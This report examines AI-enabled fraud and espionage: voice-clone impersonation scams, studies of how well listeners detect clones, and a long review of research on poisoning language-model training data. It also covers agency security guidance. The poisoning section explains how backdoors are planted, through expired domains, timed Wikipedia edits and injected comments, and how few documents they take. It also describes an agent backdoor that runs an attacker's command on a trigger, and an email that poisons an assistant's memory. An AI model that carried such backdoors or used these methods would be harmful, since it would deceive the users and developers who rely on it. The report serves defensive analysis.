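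The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* gives the losses of six victims, which range from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Together they lost about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. All three men were awaiting extradition from Europe in November, and no court had yet tested the charges.

Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian lender Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million after a similar series of messages and calls, according to two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed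 the request, and Molesini told the finance department to send the money.

Gulf News' *AI voice-cloning scam tricks Italian bank into €95 million overseas transfers*, which relays the Reuters account, reports that roughly €53 million has been recovered and €36 million is missing. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Milan prosecutors have placed a foreign national under investigation, according to one source. The bank declined to comment.

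Callers had used the name of Italy's defence minister in a similar fraud in 2025. Gulf News reports that the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad after hearing an AI imitation of a minister's voice, but the money was later recovered.

The DGSI's case of a false director was an attempt at the same kind of fraud. The manager of an industrial site took a video call from someone whose face and voice matched those of the head of the group. He suspected nothing until the caller asked him to transfer funds for a supposed acquisition, which he found unusual. He ended the call and contacted the company's management through the normal channels, and they confirmed that the director was a fake.

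A Ferrari executive stopped a similar attempt in 2024 by asking about a book the real person had recommended, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*.

Frauds like these come to light partly because money transfers leave records. A bank will eventually notice that €95 million is missing, but a company may never find out that an engineer described a training method to someone impersonating a manager.

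### Calls for passwords and files

In August 2026, callers tried to get login details from staff at several large American hedge funds. IBTimes UK's *Wall Street's Biggest Hedge Funds Didn't Get Hacked*, citing Bloomberg, says the callers used AI clones of the voices of senior executives and colleagues. However, Biometric Update's *Wall Street vishing attacks expose voice as a weak link* notes that Google's reports on what appears to be the same campaign do not confirm that the callers used cloned voices.

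Google describes callers who pose as IT staff, sometimes showing the company's real help-desk number, and send employees to a false login page. This works without voice cloning because an employee who has never met the help-desk worker has no voice to recognise. The attackers set up such traps for more than 200 companies in about five weeks. Two of the funds, Point72 and Two Sigma, reported no sign of stolen client information or affected data. Other victims evidently paid, as SC Media's *Vishing group UNC6671 now focuses on extorting M&A firms* reports more than $10 million in Bitcoin payments tracked between January and May.

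Сизов (2026) reports in *Google стверджує, що хакери телефонують фінансистам заради зламу телефона і шантажу* that the same hackers had earlier attacked technology companies, among others, for intellectual property and source code. AI developers hold such secrets, but the article does not name one as a victim.

A cloned voice can help with this type of attack. In an authorised test described in TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, a tester used the cloned voice of an IT colleague to phone a senior leader who had worked at a large business for 15 years, and got into the leader's email and shared files. The test does not show how much the clone contributed, because the tester did not try the same call with an ordinary voice.

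### Spies and AI companies

The cases that look most like espionage involve messages impersonating senior American officials. The FBI warned in May 2025 that unknown people were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in such officials' names. Its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to at least 2023 and reported that the people impersonated included members of Congress and White House and Cabinet-level officials.

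Impostors usually start with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately propose moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. Some then ask for a bank transfer, which suggests ordinary fraud. Others ask for copies of a passport, an introduction to an associate, or a code that gives them the target's contact list. They may also ask about trade and security negotiations. A foreign intelligence service would value all of this, but fraudsters can use passports and contact lists too, and the policy questions may only be a way to win trust.

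The FBI has not publicly blamed any government. *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025) reports that the FBI did not immediately disclose how many people had received the messages or who was behind them. CyberScoop describes the purpose as either obtaining sensitive or classified information or running scams. Neither warning gives the number of people who complied.

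Google attributed one set of fake video calls to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069. According to PC Gamer's *AI-assisted hacking group hits targets with a complicated 'social engineering' scam*, people in the cryptocurrency industry joined what looked like a Zoom meeting with a chief executive they might know of. The caller claimed to have technical problems and got them to run commands that installed malicious software. Google thinks the group wanted to steal cryptocurrency and to collect identities and data for further deceptions. ODNI says money is a large part of the motive for North Korea's hackers generally.

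Evidence that such calls used AI can also be weak. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant examined one such intrusion, in which a witness thought the video looked like a deepfake. Mandiant could not independently verify which AI model had produced it, according to MGR Online's *เจาะลึกภัยเงียบไซเบอร์! โมเดล AI ใหม่ OpenAI ชี้ช่องโหว่สแกมเมอร์ยกระดับปล้นคริปโตแนบเนียนขั้นสุด*.

There appears to be no public case of someone using a cloned voice to target staff at a leading AI developer. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have warned employees about other approaches, such as strangers who befriend them in person. In 2024, a suspected China-based group targeted OpenAI's staff with phishing emails, which the company's security controls blocked, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says China-Backed Phishing Attempt Targeted Employees*.

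### How well people recognise a clone

Barrington and colleagues ran two listening experiments with clones of their 220 speakers. In one, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They weren't told that some voices might be artificial. In the other, 300 people first heard two real and two AI-generated examples, then judged whether each recording in the test was real or AI-generated. Half the test recordings were clones.

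| What listeners heard | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two recordings of one real person | Same person? | The median listener answered yes every time |
| A real person and that person's clone | Same person? | The median listener answered yes 83% of the time |
| Two real people with similar voices | Same person? | The median listener answered yes 11% of the time |
| One real voice | Real or AI? | 67% correct on average |
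| One clone | Real or AI? | 61% correct on average |

The clones were therefore good copies of particular people, and the listeners were not answering yes to every pair. Even when they knew that some voices were artificial, they missed 39 percent of the clones and mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

People did better in earlier experiments. Barrington and colleagues cite three in which people were right 70, 73 and 80 percent of the time. Those experiments did not use the best commercial cloning systems of the time, and the one with the lowest score had only one English and one Chinese speaker. Better clones may therefore explain the difference, but the tests also varied in other ways.

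A cloned voice could be easier or harder to detect on a real call than in these experiments. The test recordings averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The listeners also did not know the speakers, whereas an employee might notice the boss using an odd phrase. But employees normally expect a call to be genuine and may be in a hurry. Attackers can also add traffic or crowd noise, which makes flaws in the voice harder to hear.

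These error rates make surveys about cloned calls hard to trust. Hurley cites a survey of 5,000 adults in *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker*, in which about 36 percent reported a deepfake phone or video call. Some of them may have been wrong about the call, and some of the remaining respondents may have failed to notice a clone. According to Help Net Security, 41 percent of corporate security chiefs in a Gartner survey reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous year. Gartner's figure has the same weakness, since companies can report only the fakes they have recognised.

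Security companies' investigations are a better guide to phone deception in general. Hurley reports that Mandiant attributed 11 percent of intrusions in 2025 to phone deception and 6 percent to deceptive emails. Dickinson Wright's *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026) says CrowdStrike recorded a 134 percent rise in phone-deception intrusions from 2024 to 2025. The law firm adds that not every such call uses AI, so neither company's figures measure voice cloning.

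### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Software might recognise clones better than people do, but it faces the problem that nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a company receives 100,000 calls and 10 of them use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95 percent of clones and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine calls:

- Clones caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
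- Genuine calls flagged: 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / 2,009 ≈ 0.5 percent

The security team would have to investigate more than 200 alarms for each clone it found, and would probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,500. It would also have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of missing at least one of the ten clones, if each miss is independent of the others.

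The company can do much better by looking at what callers want. Suppose callers ask for a payment, a password or a confidential file in only 200 of the calls, including all ten that use cloned voices. If employees call back after each of these 200, they make 190 unnecessary calls but can catch all ten clones.

| Method | Calls checked | Clones caught, out of 10 | Genuine calls flagged or called back |
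|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners as accurate as those in the experiment | 100,000 | 6 | 32,600 |
| Detector on every call | 100,000 | 9.5 | 2,000 |
| Detector on sensitive requests only | 200 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Calling back on sensitive requests | 200 | 10 | 190 |

The figures in the last row hold only if every return call reaches the real person. People at work are less suspicious than listeners who know that a test contains fakes, so they would raise fewer false alarms than the first row shows and also catch fewer clones.

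Barrington and colleagues note that most detection techniques do not work while a call is in progress. An alert after the call may come too late to stop a fraudulent transfer.

### Calling back on a known number

The FBI advises people to independently find the supposed caller's phone number and call it. This works no matter how good the clone is, because the attacker does not control the real person's phone. The FBI also recommends listening closely to tone and word choice, but concedes that a clone and a real voice can sound nearly identical. Gartner's advice, reported by ITPro, is more consistent because it tells companies to stop relying on training staff to spot fakes and to make verification normal practice.

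The number an employee calls has to come from the company's own records or another trusted source, because a number given in a message may reach the same fraudster, and callers can fake the number on the display. Even a familiar account may be unsafe. In April 2026, the founder of a cryptocurrency project joined a fake Teams call with someone who had the face and voice of a contact he knew. According to MGR Online, he later messaged the contact's Telegram account to suggest another meeting, and the attacker, who had taken over the account, replied that he was busy.

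The return call also has to reach the person who supposedly made the request, in this case Intesa's chief executive. If Fideuram's finance staff had phoned Molesini, he would have confirmed the transfers, because he believed they were genuine. The lawyer's call to Molesini did not work as a check either, because the fraudsters had arranged it.

A call-back rule also stops impostors who use no AI. At the American company DirecTech, a receptionist nearly bought $500 gift cards after receiving emails and a phone call in the chief executive's name. Hurley reports that staff there must now verify such requests through a second, internal channel. Employees may hesitate to question an impatient boss, so the rule works best if senior managers tell them it has no exceptions.

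## Experiments on poisoning training data

To poison training data, an attacker has to get hostile text into a collection of millions or billions of documents, and a model has to learn from it. For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could place the text and studied its effects. More recently, they have also measured how hard the text is to place, how much of it is needed to affect a model, and whether the effect survives the rest of training.

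### Aims and entry points

Some poisoners want to degrade a model, for example by making it answer with nonsense whenever a certain subject comes up. Others want a backdoor with a hidden trigger. A propagandist is more likely to want the model to repeat a false claim to everyone who asks, with no trigger. An attack can combine these aims. The best-known experiment, for example, uses a backdoor to make the model produce nonsense.

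Poisoned text can enter at several stages of training. Anyone can publish a web page and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training, but the developer will filter the data and train the model further afterwards. Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach, because developers usually select it themselves or commission it from contractors. The theft from Mercor showed that outsiders can break into such a contractor and copy its data, but not that they can alter it.

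A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat a false claim from a page it finds while answering. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect ends when the search engine drops the page. Users can't tell whether the model learned the claim in training or looked it up, because the wrong answer looks the same. Assistants that keep notes about their users have a similar weakness. The Hacker News' *Data Poisoning* describes a July 2026 attack in which a single email makes an assistant save a false claim about its user, which then influences its answers in later sessions.

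### Expired web addresses and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) described two ways to get material into a training set without guessing which pages a developer will collect.

The first attack, which is the one in NIST's taxonomy, is to buy domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues applied it to image datasets by looking for domains that had expired. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

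Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead of an image. They then tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent of the dataset), a model trained on the data misidentified a chosen image as intended in 60 percent of attempts.

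The second method poisons the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. Wikipedia makes these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live page quickly, but if an attacker edits an article just before the program reaches it, the text stays in the copy. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95 and 25.3 percent of articles in the other languages they examined.

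The researchers made no edits themselves and acknowledge that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below those shares. Wikipedia is also a small part of current training data. It makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection, so poisoning 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004 percent of the collection.

Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download program to check them. The check also discards many harmless images. For one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of 3.3 million pictures were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper had no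 hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness but may not have fixed it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the first method. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious domains in their sample from LAION-400M.

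### Why 250 documents were enough

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, the attacker would need billions of tokens of hostile text, so large models seemed fairly safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

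The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a chosen keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the keyword and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

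They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for an output of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log Q(yₜ | cₜ))

where Q is the probability that the model gave each token yₜ in its context cₜ. Text that picks each token at random from 200 equally likely ones has a perplexity of 200, while fluent text scores far lower. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50.

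The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, with the increase exceeding 200 by the end of training. According to Anthropic's published curves, the smallest model reached an increase of about 240 with that number of documents, while the 7 and 13 billion parameter models reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes were close together.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016 percent. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if every model had required the same poisoned share that worked for the smallest one.

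| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take more than 200,000 poisoned documents. If a fixed number is enough, adding more clean text doesn't protect the developer, and a larger collection gives the attacker more places to plant the documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The keyword probably helped too, because clean text almost never contains it and so gives the model almost no examples that contradict what the poisoned documents taught it.

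In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

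Many summaries overstate how broadly the pre-training result applies. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, which is small for a current model. The attack made models produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than useful sabotage. Souly and colleagues also did not give the pre-trained models the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model receives. In a related test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

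Anthropic adds that it is harder for an attacker to ensure that a developer collects the poisoned documents than to produce enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

### Getting past the filters and later training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted under someone else's article ends up in a training set. They worked with saved copies of web pages, replacing existing comments with their own text, and posted nothing on live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. The usual software for extracting text kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters for quality and language:

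0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection, which automated posting could manage. The real number may be much higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and many sites require an account or check comments before they appear. The comments were also about 38 words long, roughly a thirtieth of the average poisoned document in the gibberish experiment. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would not be enough.

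Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models learned the preference. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, but a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15 percent.

A different experiment found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then gave each model clean fine-tuning, safety training and practice at its tasks. They wanted the finished agent to run a command of the attacker's choosing when it met a trigger. This is much closer to what a spy would want than gibberish, because such a command could give the attacker access to the user's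 computer.

With 0.1 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of test prompts for the 4-billion-weight model, 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1 percent for the 600-million-weight model. The trigger in these tests was ordinary text that could occur in the user's own request. A rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would encounter it worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts, even with the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command.

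Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try succeeded. A rate of 92.7 percent on this measure could mean that the agent obeys the attacker in only about 8 percent of individual tries. That would still be serious for an agent that thousands of people use every day.

The amount of poison is also far less realistic than in the gibberish experiment. At 0.1 percent, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. In a run with 20 times as many documents, it worked on 0.8 percent, so both figures are partly noise. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. A harmful action that has to survive later training therefore seems to need far more poison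 than gibberish does, though nobody has directly compared the two.

The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why size helped in one case and hurt in the other. Fine-tuning may weaken a brand preference by teaching the model to answer more neutrally, whereas a clean dataset contains nothing that corrects a rule about an obscure trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mathematically derives scaling rules that vary with training conditions, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a universal constant.

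### Where the Chinese ministry's 11.2 percent comes from

On 5 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security published a warning about polluted training data on its WeChat account. According to Zou (2025), in the China Daily report *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, the ministry considers contaminated data a risk to national security. Vientiane Times' *China’s Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, which reprints a Global Times text, includes the most quoted figure, that harmful output can rise by 11.2 percent if 0.01 percent of the training data is false.

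That text names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It probably describes the same warning as China Daily but names the wrong ministry, since the day and much of the wording match. *AI*, a commentary in Beijing Review (Lan, 2025), also attributes the warning to the Ministry of State Security.

The ministry's figure probably comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in which Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small amounts of a standard training set with false medical articles written by AI. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted press report, over 10 percent of the answers contained wrong information when 0.01 percent of the data was vaccine misinformation. At 0.001 percent, over 7 percent of the answers were harmful. The first result fits the ministry's figure,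 but reports of the warning do not name a source, so the link is an inference.

If this is correct, the warning was a general rule about AI based on a finding about vaccines. The phrase "rise by 11.2 percent" is also ambiguous. If a model gives 10 harmful answers in 100, a relative rise of 11.2 percent brings the number to about 11, while a rise of 11.2 percentage points brings it to about 21. Accounts of the experiment also differ. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content with 0.001 percent of the training data poisoned, after the researchers added 2,000 articles to a set of 100 billion tokens. The figures may refer to different models or different measures.

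Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. They assumed that the poisoned share of the training data must stay the same, and Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as their own model. If the number of articles needed were instead nearly constant, 2,000 would be enough. But that pattern may not hold for false claims, because the training set mentioned each of the medical topics more than 200,000 times on average, and most of those mentions presumably contradict the false articles. A model has no such correct information about a made-up keyword.

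### Looking for the poison

Inspecting the data by hand is impractical at this scale. If the 260 billion tokens in the gibberish experiment came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, the 250 poisoned documents would be among 260 million. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. An automatic filter that wrongly rejected 1 percent of clean documents would discard 2.6 million of them, and it would be useful only if it also caught the poisoned ones.

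Existing filters mainly remove low-quality text. In the comment experiment, hostile comments passed the filters about as often as natural ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved the meaning of about two thirds of the planted claims.

A fixed threshold also makes filtering less effective. If 100 poisoned documents are too few and 250 are enough, the attack's success depends on how many get past the filter. An attacker can compensate for a filter that stops 90 percent of them by planting ten times as many. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, which forces the attacker to control many sites. However, this would also remove rare but accurate material.

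Poisoning is also hard to detect by testing the finished model. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean ones. The medical models also did as well as before on standard tests. A tester who knows the trigger can expose a backdoor at once, but only the attacker knows it. Anthropic nevertheless thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the text first and the developer can examine both the data and the model afterwards. This helps a developer that keeps its training data and investigates after something goes wrong, but it helps much less before anyone suspects an attack.

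Checking what a model does may be more practical. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that this caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, though about one in five alarms was false. The method needs a reliable database for the subject, which exists for drugs and diseases but not for most political claims. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the software may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger or whether the model contains a backdoor.

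### The Pravda network

The clearest case of suspected poisoning outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, says that the network had over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites did not seem to be aimed at human readers, so their main purpose was apparently to fill the training data of language models, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming".

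The network's output is large enough to take seriously. If the articles averaged 500 tokens, a year's worth would come to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.018 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Filtering and removing duplicates would reduce that share, perhaps drastically, because such a network publishes similar stories many times.

According to The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in spring 2025 that the network was influencing popular chatbots. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The auditor was testing for those claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat them in ordinary use.

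It also does not show that the models learned the claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If no serious newspaper has covered an obscure false story, a search may return little except the network's own pages, which the chatbot then summarises. Researchers who dispute the grooming explanation point to these gaps in search results, often called "data voids". On this view, the network benefits from covering subjects that nobody else does, and its effect on training may be negligible.

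It is hard to tell from an audit of a finished chatbot whether its answers come from the model or from search results. *LLMs as information warriors* (2024) tested three chatbots on Russian claims about the war in Ukraine, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. All three were connected to search engines, and Google replaced the model behind its chatbot between the two rounds. A change in the answers could therefore have come from the new model, different search results, or chance.

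Auditors could learn more by asking each question twice, with web search on and off. If the false claim disappears when search is off, it came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from a news report or social media post that repeated it rather than from the network itself. A 2025 investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab found the network cited on Wikipedia and X as well as by chatbots. The investigation is listed in *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results.

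The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's domains from their training data, along with other sites under EU sanctions. They believed they were the first to filter a language model's training data this way. Blocking known domains is easy and requires no judgement about individual articles, but it does not remove copies on other sites, and the network can register new domains. It also does not stop a chatbot from finding the pages through a search engine.

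### Has any state poisoned a deployed model?

No state has been publicly documented changing the behaviour of a deployed model by poisoning its training data. The closest case is the Pravda network, whose output serves Russian interests and seems to be aimed at language models. Audits have found chatbots repeating the network's claims, but there is no evidence that those claims entered a model's weights, so the audits show only that search-linked chatbots can spread propaganda.

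Government interest in data poisoning is not evidence that attacks have occurred. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) examined data poisoning as part of a project on foreign influence, supported by the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. The Chinese warning of 2025 described a danger using figures that probably came from laboratory experiments. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) summarises a report of a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large models, with a risk of foreign interference. The summary is AI-generated, and even if such a trade exists, the first suspects would be people doing it for money.

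The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. A successful propaganda campaign would be hard to hide for long, because anyone who asked a chatbot the right question would see the false claim. A backdoor meant for spying could stay hidden much longer, because ordinary tests would probably miss it. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular model was trained on the Pravda articles or any other text. A developer could settle much of the argument over the network by training two small models that differ only in whether their training data includes its articles, then asking both about the network's claims.

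## Protective guidance from agencies and security practice at AI companies

Security agencies have published advice for companies on guarding against model poisoning, stolen weights, careless use of chatbots and approaches by foreign spies, although nobody has publicly documented a state poisoning a deployed model. Most of the guidance lists measures without information on how well they work, so a company with limited money has to judge that from other evidence.

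### Signed datasets and outside suppliers

The most detailed guidance on training data is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

Much of the advice relies on digital signatures. The curator of a dataset computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the curator issued exactly this data. To swap the file undetected, an attacker would also have to steal the key. The NSA wants anyone who edits the data to sign the new version, and it wants the company to record each change in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. If the ledger fails its check before a training run, the company should cancel the run and audit the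 whole database.

A valid signature shows only that the data has not changed since someone signed it. If a curator unknowingly signs a collection containing 250 poisoned web pages, those pages get a valid signature too. Text gathered directly from the web has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA therefore advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now, which would exclude many smaller developers from the cheapest source of text. The agency also admits that filtering out malicious material at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor".

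Later experiments have weakened some of the other advice. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. But more clean data did not stop the attack Souly and colleagues tested. The agency also suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a slow change points to ordinary changes in its input. But a backdoor may cause no visible change, as with the poisoned agents Hu and colleagues built.

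In March 2026, agencies from eight countries published a revised version of an Australian guide to the AI supply chain. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists quarantine as one of the main additions. Under quarantine, a company keeps outside data on an isolated system and scans it for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving it to its own systems.

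The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also covers downloaded models. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the file. NCSC-NZ recommends formats that hold only weights and notes that they rarely have significant downsides. This is some of the best advice in the guide, because it takes little effort to follow and closes off a common route for malicious software. The weights can still contain a backdoor.

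The guide is less reliable on how often poisoning happens. According to NCSC-NZ, an earlier joint publication "confirmed" that attackers have begun to poison training data. That publication appears to be the 2025 guidance, in which the NSA calls poisoning a viable threat but describes no actual attack. Unless the agencies have evidence they haven't published, "confirmed" is too strong.

### Advice for firms that may attract spies

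*Secure Innovation* is guidance for technology start-ups that focuses more on people and business deals than on data. It comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies agreed on five principles in October 2023. Each country then wrote its own version, according to NZSIS's *Secure Innovation*. CPO Magazine reports that the threats covered include insiders, foreign travel, suppliers, investors who want access to confidential information, and foreign laws that can force a company to hand over its assets.

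The American version states that "it is not possible to protect everything against every threat", as quoted by MeriTalk, and advises small companies to set priorities. In Britain, NPSA's *Secure Innovation* describes a scheme that part-funds security reviews by approved specialists for up to 500 early-stage technology organisations.

The DGSI gives French companies more specific rules. It wants a company's IT charter to set the level of sensitivity above which staff must keep a document out of AI tools, and to list the software they may install on work devices. Staff should also tell their manager or client when they have used AI for a piece of work. The DGSI asks companies to report suspicious events to a dedicated email address.

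The DGSI's leaflet of April 2026 shows why the agency wants a list of permitted software. An exporter had to install a program to handle paperwork for a foreign market. The program worked, but it also secretly installed a second application that constantly monitored the internal network and could schedule tasks. The exporter's security system flagged the program as suspicious. The DGSI does not say who wrote the second application or whether it sent any data abroad.

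In its risk-based analysis, written with French research and regulatory bodies, ANSSI advises companies to identify which essential processes rely on an AI system before deciding how strictly to protect it. Participants in the crisis exercise based on this analysis recommended keeping training environments strictly separate from the systems that serve customers, and releasing a limited version of a product for security tests before the full launch. These recommendations do not bind the participants or the organisers. ANSSI offers the exercise materials free in English so that any company can run its own exercise.

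The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in 2024 for companies that run models. Its main measures, according to BABL AI's *NSA Unveils Comprehensive Guidance for Secure Deployment of AI Systems*, include hardening the software interfaces to the weights, protecting the weights in hardware and logging attempts to access them. More recently, the Five Eyes agencies have advised organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and keep people in charge of them, as Edwards reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the three US agencies have since added for handling agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing.

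### How the measures work

Two-person access means that nobody can copy the weights alone. One employee makes the request, and the system carries it out only after another authorised employee approves it. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights or letting a fraudster trick them into copying them. If these chances are independent, the company's overall risk is:

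| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

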